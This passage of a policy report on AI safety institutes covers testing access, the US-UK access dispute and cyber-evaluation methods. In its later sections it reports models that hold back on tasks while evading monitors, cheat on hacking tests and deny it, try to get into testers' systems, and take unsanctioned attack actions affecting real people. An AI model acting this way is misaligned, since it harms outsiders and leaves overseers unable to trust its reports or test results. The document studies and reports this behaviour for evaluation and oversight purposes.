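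Membership in the network doesn't guarantee access to models, as Britain's loss of early access in autumn 2026 showed. It also doesn't guarantee access to other members' results, because a company's agreement with one institute may prevent that institute from sharing confidential findings. The network is a good place to learn how to test models, but a small country can't assume it will hear about a dangerous model in time.

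### What a small country can borrow

The easiest tools and research to borrow are those that work the same way in every country. A practice network for hacking tests needs little translation, and several other institutes already use Britain's free testing software. A small country can also use published findings about open-weight models, because its staff can check them by downloading the same model and repeating a few of the tests. Research on whether a model can detect that it is being tested is equally useful in any country.

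The first job to do locally is testing in the country's own languages. The members of the 2025 exercise divided this work well. They designed the test together, and people who knew each language checked the translations and judged the answers. Fluent speakers can tell whether a request for help with fraud sounds natural, and whether a polite reply gives the criminal useful advice. A foreign institute is unlikely to do this for a language with two million speakers unless someone pays it to.

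AI in public services is also hard to test from abroad. The blog hey.paris asks what the AI systems in Australian government services can do and how well they handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules, which a British laboratory would have no reason to find out. The blog also argues that Australia needs to offer its partners more than "a willingness to participate". Australia could contribute tests for countries that import all their AI, as most countries do.

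Australia's early job advertisements covered much more than that, including chemical and biological misuse, hacking, loss of human control and manipulation of public opinion. At about $5 million a year, the institute could afford fewer than 20 technical staff under the worked budget's assumptions, and fewer at Australian salaries. It would do better to keep one or two experts on each international subject, enough to recognise when a foreign result matters for Australia, and to assign most of its testers to Australian uses of AI.

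### One institute for Africa

Even a small national institute would be out of reach for many countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single African institute as part of a five-point plan. The other four points are protecting the human rights of the people most at risk, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union. The paper reports that only 26.8% of the African states it measured had taken concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had its own AI safety institute, although some had teams that respond to computer attacks.

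Countries would get more from a shared institute than from spending the same money separately. Divided equally among the African Union's 55 members, the $12.2 million budget would come to about $220,000 each, roughly the cost of one technical post. A shared staff of 40 could test frontier models, which one person could not do, and could also work on problems that cross borders. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and faked videos and AI-generated hate speech that inflamed ethnic conflict in Ethiopia. A test that detects such material in Kiswahili would be useful in several countries.

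A continental institute might also have more bargaining power. Most African countries buy AI from American and Chinese companies, which have little reason to answer questions from one small ministry. A request on behalf of 55 governments would be harder to ignore, though the institute would still have no legal power to compel an answer.

The politics are less favourable. Members would have to agree on a host country, on who pays when others don't, and on which languages to test first, since 25 is a small fraction of the languages spoken on the continent. Some of the risks the paper describes come from governments. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that the authorities will use face recognition cameras against opponents, and those authorities would be part-owners of the institute. A national institute under the same ministers would be hardly any freer to investigate, so the better remedy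 is a rule that no single government can stop a report.

A shared institute would still need someone in each country to pass on reports and act on warnings. Where a country has a team that responds to computer attacks, that team could do this with one extra person trained in AI. Segun and colleagues also mention earlier calls for a regional AI safety taskforce under the African AI Council, which could be a cheaper way to begin. Before asking all 55 countries to pay, five or six willing ones could test the same chatbot in their main languages and would soon find out whether they could share staff and money.

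## Getting access to models before release

Even a well-funded institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. What it learns depends on how much the developer shares and how early. A third party can also easily interrupt the arrangement, as the White House showed in autumn 2026.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers usually get limited access, little information and not much time. It sorts access to the model into three broad levels. With "black-box" access, testers send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, or permission to retrain it on the testers' own examples. With "white-box" access, testers can see and alter all of those calculations. The table splits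 black-box access into three rows because timing and safeguards make a large difference. It also covers access to internal documents.

| What the institute gets | What it can find out | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer can make the model do | Anything before the public has the model |
| The same product before release | Whether known tricks defeat the safeguards, while the company can still repair them | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
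| A version with safeguards removed | How much the model could help a hacker or a poisoner | How often it does something very rare |
| Partial view of the internals, or retraining (grey-box) | The likelihood of a rare answer, and whether retraining brings out a hidden ability | Much about why the model behaves as it does |
| Full view of the internals (white-box) | Whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test | What the company did in training and what it found |
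| Internal documents | Whether the company's own tests support its public claims | Whether the documents are complete |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, because 0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the company lets testers see these probabilities, they can calculate how likely a particular answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the answer to appear. This works only for answers whose wording the tester has thought of.

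Full access to a model's internals would help most with models that recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra often did. Testers could look for the internal pattern that accompanies this recognition, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that testers had missed when they only asked the model questions.

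None of this requires a copy of the model's weights, or parameters. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers study them remotely, or invite the testers to its offices. An institute should probably prefer this, because keeping its own copies would give thieves a second place to steal them from. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

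Internal documents can show whether a company has reported only its most flattering results. If it reports only how its model did with the safeguards on, for example, the model looks safer than it would be once somebody got past them. Companies rarely share full test reports, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to source code, training data and internal results as "highly limited", and access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion. An easier option is a written assurance, such as the one OpenAI gave the evaluator METR, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

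The length of access matters as much as its depth. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can run their existing tests and find the obvious faults, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access also carries a risk, since a company may change the model during those 20 days and release a version the institute never tested. One solution is for the company to lend the institute an early version for building the tests and the final version for a short rerun.

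### What the voluntary agreements cover

The American centre has agreements with five developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. These three cover joint research and testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers "may" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests the centre can't insist on them.

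Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published its confidentiality terms. In 2024 the British government said that its institute would publish selected results but hold back proprietary, sensitive and security-related details. People could easily disagree about what counts as sensitive, so the institute's publications are a better guide to what it will disclose.

In July 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, as they normally did then. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*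 (2026). The institute reported the incident on 4 August and no longer leaves the connection on by default.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation. The institute's staff reran the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The paper found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

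So a British tester can publish unflattering findings about a company whose goodwill it needs. But this was a fairly easy test of its independence, because the attack had already reached outsiders and would have been hard to keep quiet. A critical report that a company wanted to stop, on a model it was about to sell, would be much stronger evidence. After the accident, companies can also fairly ask how the institute will contain a model before they lend it one without safeguards.

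### Washington decides who goes first

Until 2026, AI companies chose who could use a new model early. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Over the summer, the White House took over some of these decisions.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Later that month the government temporarily barred foreign users from both models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that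 the Commerce Department was worried that people could get around the safeguards.

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. An official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation "voluntary" and that CNBC's sources disputed this.

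The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability on 3 August, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Foreign governments therefore had no published rule on when their testers might get access to models.

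### The British dispute

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and offered it only to American organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the British institute, the first time it had left the institute out. British testers still had access to OpenAI's Astra, which they tested at around the same time. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

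On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

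A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners access "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

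A model that finds unknown weaknesses in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them yet, so a government might reasonably want its own agencies to have access first. This security argument justifies a head start of days or weeks, with a date for the handover, but it doesn't explain why the two countries' testers couldn't work at the same time, as they had on earlier models.

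While the request was in effect, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House's voluntary safety accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They had good reason then not to quarrel with the White House over British testers.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could again share unreleased models with the institute. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026). But in November the institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, so OpenAI at least was cooperating.

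Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, counting from the launch. Some accounts present Anthropic's decision on that model as a response to the White House request. That may be right, but only if officials made the request, or a similar one, more than three weeks before anyone reported it.

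### Three ways to secure access

A government that doesn't want to depend on companies' goodwill can require access by law, make it a condition of selling in the country, or offer them something in return. Britain is an unusual test of these options because Google DeepMind is based in London. Most countries, like Chile, have no frontier developer.

With a legal power, an institute could order a developer to provide a specified level of access a set number of days before release. Britain would need new legislation for this, a gap that a Commons committee has also identified, while the EU already has a power to request information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual start, in which companies at first only notify the government before training a frontier model. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval.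 Even the notice would let testers prepare months ahead.

Such a law is strongest where the developer has offices and assets that a court can reach. If Chile ordered an American company to give it access to an unreleased model, the company could ignore the order, and Chile's main sanction would be to ban its products. In a country like Chile, the law would therefore work as a condition on sales. Even in Britain, an order in September might have outweighed an informal American request, but not a formal export ban like the one in June.

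How much a government can demand as a condition of sale depends on the size of its market. Suppose Chile accounts for 0.3% of a company's $40 billion in yearly revenue, or $120 million. To keep that revenue, the company would probably lend its model for a week and answer questions. If Chile demanded a month, the company would release the model there a month late rather than delay the worldwide launch. The delay would still be useful, because Chilean testers could check the model before local hospitals and banks used it. But it would not stop a criminal in another country from using the model against those hospitals.

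A sales condition also fails for a model that isn't for sale. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers at launch, so Britain would have had no sales to block.

Small countries could make the condition easier to meet by accepting a test by another institute or an independent auditor. Such audits may soon be more widely available. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But an auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a country that relies on one should ask to see the full report and to know how much access the auditor had.

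An institute can get access without a law if it offers companies something in return. The British institute already provides skilled testing that companies would otherwise have to buy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could offer more as an "honest broker" that belongs to neither AI superpower. They suggest research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Chile could offer tests in Chilean Spanish or supervised trials of a medical chatbot in its public clinics. Companies would probably welcome that, but they would be much less willing to lend a hacking model without safeguards to Chile and 50 other countries, since each additional tester could leak it.

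An exchange with the companies would not have prevented the September dispute either, because the companies weren't objecting and Britain had to persuade Washington. Britain might make another such dispute less likely by offering American agencies its test results as soon as it has them, so that British testing speeds up the American review.

Chile would do best to use different approaches for different products. It could require a local test for AI in public services, where the state is the customer and can refuse to buy. It could bargain for help with its languages and clinics. It will have to rely on other countries' institutes for information about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, and it should ask them in advance what they would be free to share.

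### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary access is fast. The British institute was testing models within months of its founding, before a law requiring access could have been passed. Companies may also be more candid when access is voluntary. A company that wants help may explain where it thinks its safeguards are weak, but if it faces a legal demand, its lawyers may decide the least it can hand over. Companies also have to trust that their secrets won't leak or be used in an enforcement case. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers often commission outside tests that no law requires, which suggests they see some benefit in them.

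The argument about candour is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Voluntary access has sometimes been limited, as the short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. A legal duty could also preserve much of the trust if the law kept testers separate from the officials who impose fines.

The argument against voluntary access is that a developer can end it at any time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives voluntary commitments a failing grade for accountability because no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a model. The paper was written in April, before the American export restrictions in June showed that the US government had considerable power to compel developers. An institute in any other country may therefore lose its access through a decision by either the developer or the US government.

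An institute that depends on companies for access to models may also be reluctant to criticise them. The British institute published its report on the Mythos 5 accident on 4 August, and Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model four weeks later. There is no evidence that the report was the reason, and the White House's policy is a better explanation. Anthropic also later published its own investigation of the accident. But a company that shares models voluntarily doesn't have to explain a refusal, so a director drafting the next critical report could reasonably worry about losing access.

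A sensible compromise is to set a small legal minimum and leave further cooperation voluntary. The law could require companies to notify the institute of a release, give it ten working days with a version without safeguards, and provide written reasons for any refusal. Deeper access, such as a view of the model's internals, would still depend on agreement. The risk is that companies treat the minimum as the most they will give.

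An institute can show whether its access to models is getting worse, without any new law, by publishing a record of that access. For each major model, it could list how many days it had for testing, whether the safeguards were off, and whether it saw the company's own results. If the days fell from 15 to four over a year, or a model was missing from the list, Parliament and the public would know before the quality of the institute's reports declined.

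## Testing a model and reporting the result

Once an institute has obtained a model, it has to turn a general worry about the model into a result that other people can use. The British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good example to follow from start to finish because the testers published much of the design.

### From a harm to a published result

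The harm in this case was an AI system taking over a company's computer network without human help. The testers already had a large set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real attack may chain dozens of steps over several days, so a model that does well on the challenges might still fail at a full attack.

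Security experts therefore built a practice network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network. Counting the steps a model completes lets testers distinguish a model that fails at the start from one that fails just short of the end.

The score also needs a human baseline. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Timing real people would be better, but ten experts working 20 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $30,000 for this one network. In chemistry and biology, AISI compared models with experts who had doctorates. The models now do better than the experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment has failed.

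Next, the model needs the tools an attacker would have, such as a command line, standard hacking programs and somewhere to keep notes. It also needs enough tokens to plan, make mistakes and recover from them. The testers allowed 100 million tokens for each run of The Last Ones.

A language model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same task can go very differently. The testers ran Mythos Preview ten times. It took over the whole network in three runs, which no model had done before. Across all ten runs, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

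On a practice network, a program can check whether the model has completed each step. A person or another AI model has to judge a long written answer. An AI grader is faster, but testers first have to find out whether its grades are reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a statistical method for this, one of many tools in its *Updates on AISI's work*.

Somebody then has to read the transcript, which is the record of what the model did in a single run. It can fill dozens of pages, and may show that a tool crashed or that the model reached the answer in a way nobody intended. Reviewing transcripts has been part of the job since at least December 2024, when the US AISI (2024) and its British counterpart included it in their report on OpenAI's o1. A reviewer from outside the team should also check the conclusion, because people who have spent months building a test may want a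 dramatic result.

The company, ministers and the public need different reports. The company needs the transcripts of every failure, early enough to fix the problems. Ministers need a short summary, as in the letter to Burnham. The public needs the design, the scores and the limits, without details that would help an attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years but shared the results mainly with government and companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Mythos Preview report was more open. It stated that the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

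### Inspect

The British institute released Inspect, its free testing software, in spring 2024. A tester supplies a set of problems, a "solver" and a "scorer". The solver determines how the model works on a problem, whether by answering once or by using tools for several hours. The scorer compares the answer with the correct one or checks whether the model reached its goal. Inspect sends each problem to the model, repeats it as many times as the tester asks and saves a full log. If the model runs programs of its own, Inspect can keep them inside a sandbox, a computer sealed off so that mistakes should do no harm outside it.

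Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicine doses. A tester could write 200 questions with a pharmacist, put them to the current chatbot, and then test its replacement on the same questions by changing a single setting. Another country's institute could repeat the test exactly, which matters because small differences in method changed the scores in the joint international exercises.

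The institute has added to Inspect since 2024. Testers can now download dozens of ready-made evaluations, and two newer programs, Inspect Scout and Transect, help reviewers find the important parts of long transcripts. But none of this software can assess whether the questions are good. Because testers in several countries use Inspect, an undetected bug could distort all their results.

### How far open models lag behind

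In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little security knowledge could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest would typically require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then looked for an earlier closed model with a score similar to the open-weight model's and counted the months between the two releases.

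GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. These comparisons give the headline range of four to seven months.

The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking when it was released. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. But a run of 100 million tokens cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek.

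The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The low token limit was another possible weakness, so its testers repeated the comparison on 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the same pairs of models still matched. They regard the evidence from practice networks as weaker because they have only a few such networks.

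The study also does not show how quickly open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability jumped in April. In late July, a joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, still trailed the leading American closed models. The American centre also tracks hacking ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task. The Decoder reported that American and Chinese models are both improving, and that the Chinese ones have remained behind throughout.

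### A test before release

From 10 to 13 November 2026, the British institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest practice network. Its staff had spent five months building and securing the network. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped them, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

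| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than the fastest run, which dominated the headlines. That run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview first completed the weakly defended Last Ones.

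Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team. It was also smaller than most company networks. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network when they start with some access to it, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The next version will test these abilities separately. The institute nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this network required.

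### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 40% of a certain kind of hacking task. An institute gives a model 40 such tasks, and the model solves 12, or 30%. That is 10 percentage points below the limit, but another 40 tasks of the same kind would probably have produced a different score.

The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, from 16% to 44%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 18% to 45%. If testers calculated such intervals for many models, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their model.

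Because 40% lies inside the interval, the institute can't be confident that the model's true rate is below the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 40% would solve 12 or fewer of 40 tasks about one time in eight. The interval narrows with more tasks.

| Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval | Below the 40% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% | Unclear |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% | Only just |
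| 120 of 400 | 30% | 26% to 35% | Yes |
| 152 of 400 | 38% | 33% to 43% | Unclear |

As the last row shows, even 400 tasks may be too few when the score is close to the limit. Distinguishing a true rate of 38% from one of 40% would take more than 2,000 tasks. A standard that sets such a limit should therefore also state what happens when the interval includes the limit.

The 400 tasks have to be different from one another. Running 40 tasks ten times each would also give 400 results, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The extra runs would show how reliably the model solves those 40 tasks but reveal little about any others. The British institute has published HiBayES, statistical software for results grouped in this way. Another of its programs, optstop, saves money by continuing a test only where the estimate is still uncertain.

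Real tests often have small samples. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs in May 2026, up from three of ten for the first version in April. These results alone are too few to show that the newer version was better. The intervals are wide, at 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version probably was better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that the first version had failed to complete.

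The difference is much clearer in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private evaluator working with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The intervals for their success rates are 32% to 45% and 11% to 20%, which are too far apart for luck to be a plausible explanation.

On Zero Energy, 12 successes in 12 runs give an interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate. Twelve runs were enough here because the result was so extreme. But all 12 were on one network, so they can't be used to estimate the success rate on company networks in general.

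### Too little effort

A statistical interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the error from stopping a model too early. Stopping early mattered less until recently because, as AISI explained earlier in 2026, models tended to get stuck however many tokens they had. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer.

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with different token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, a current frontier model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

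A low limit also distorts comparisons over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. In February, the British institute estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With a limit of 50 million, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper. A minister who relies on the cheaper tests would therefore underestimate both the current danger and how fast it is growing.

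The institute now tests models at several computing limits and looks for the point where the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the report should present it as a minimum. Some subjects don't need this expense. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model reached its best score within the usual limit. More computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

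Extra tokens won't help if the model deliberately holds back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. This behaviour, known as sandbagging, is hard to detect from scores alone. Failure on tasks that a model's predecessor could solve is only weak evidence of sandbagging, because newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, and most of these failures are probably not deliberate. In 2025 the British institute compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, and testers will probably need to use several of them together.

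### Models that recognise a test

Hiding a test from a model is difficult even for professionals. In April 2026 the British institute described an experiment in which its staff put an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox on their own research platform. Although they had tried to remove identifying clues, the agent found out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the staff's research.

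When a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a network it knows is fake has still shown that it can break in. GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate of recognition is therefore a bigger problem for the institute's research on supervision than for the Zero Energy result. OpenAI lists recognition among the limitations of its behaviour tests for GPT-6 Astra.

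Refusals cause a similar difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. A model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it, so each refusal makes the finding of no sabotage a little less informative.

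Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using real code and ordinary file names instead of an invented company's. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. That may be too pessimistic, because testers might be able to suppress the recognition inside the model, but most institutes rarely get the access this requires.

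### Tasks unlike real use

Two tests gave opposite results when comparing GPT-6 Astra's behaviour with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation, based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In the British institute's simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in 29.2% of runs, a higher rate than Sol's (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Both results could be right, because a model may be more careful than its predecessor in everyday programming and less careful when its task is to hack. A buyer who wants a coding assistant should give more weight to OpenAI's test, and an institute planning its next hacking exercise should give more to the British one.

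Hacking tests have become more realistic during 2026 but still differ from real conditions. After the Mythos Preview test in April, the British institute planned to build networks with active monitoring and a team that responds to attacks. Zero Energy had better defences than The Last Ones but still had nobody guarding it. Irregular instead used real systems, which it grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra improved on the easy, medium and hard groups but solved none of the "elite" challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean that it can break into any system.

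Models can also pass a test by cheating, which makes the task easier than real use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the British institute found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on hacking tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for the solution. The Decoder reported that another model, given a task that testers had accidentally made impossible, tried to get into the institute's own testing systems. A copied answer shows that a model can search, but it doesn't show that the model can hack. Testers can read the transcripts and discard such runs, but the study's rates are minimums, so some cheating probably goes unnoticed.

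Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. The British institute left internet access on in its July hacking exercise because real attackers have it. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both misused that access, and unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of 122 runs across all models, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after introducing live monitoring.

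Zero Energy ran without internet access. This protected outsiders but denied the models information that a criminal's model could look up in seconds. Testers could put copies of useful websites inside the sandbox, though a model might detect that the pages never change.

### What the tests have changed

Claims that institute tests have changed something are much easier to find than proof. The best evidence concerns particular flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This counts as a documented effect because OpenAI, which made the repair, named the tester and the product. OpenAI also checks new models against safeguard bypasses that testers found earlier, so one discovery can improve several later models.

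The larger totals are harder to verify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of dozens of vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of the science ministry, which was responsible for the institute at the time and had a reason to present its work favourably. Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found. In December 2025 the UK government said that safeguards were improving and that the institute was working with companies to strengthen them, but that testers could still get around every system's safeguards in some way. The companies also employ their own testers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

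An institute could settle much of this by publishing each year how many flaws it reported to each company, how many the company confirmed and how long the repairs took. It would not need to describe the flaws.

There is less evidence of an effect on releases. The UK government claims in a factsheet that its institute "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", but no company appears to have said publicly that it delayed a model because of an institute's result.

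GPT-6.2 Astra is the most promising recent case. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that after the British institute tested a pre-release version, it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. This does not show that the testing led to those measures. The institute finished testing on 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report four days later, which left little time for major changes.

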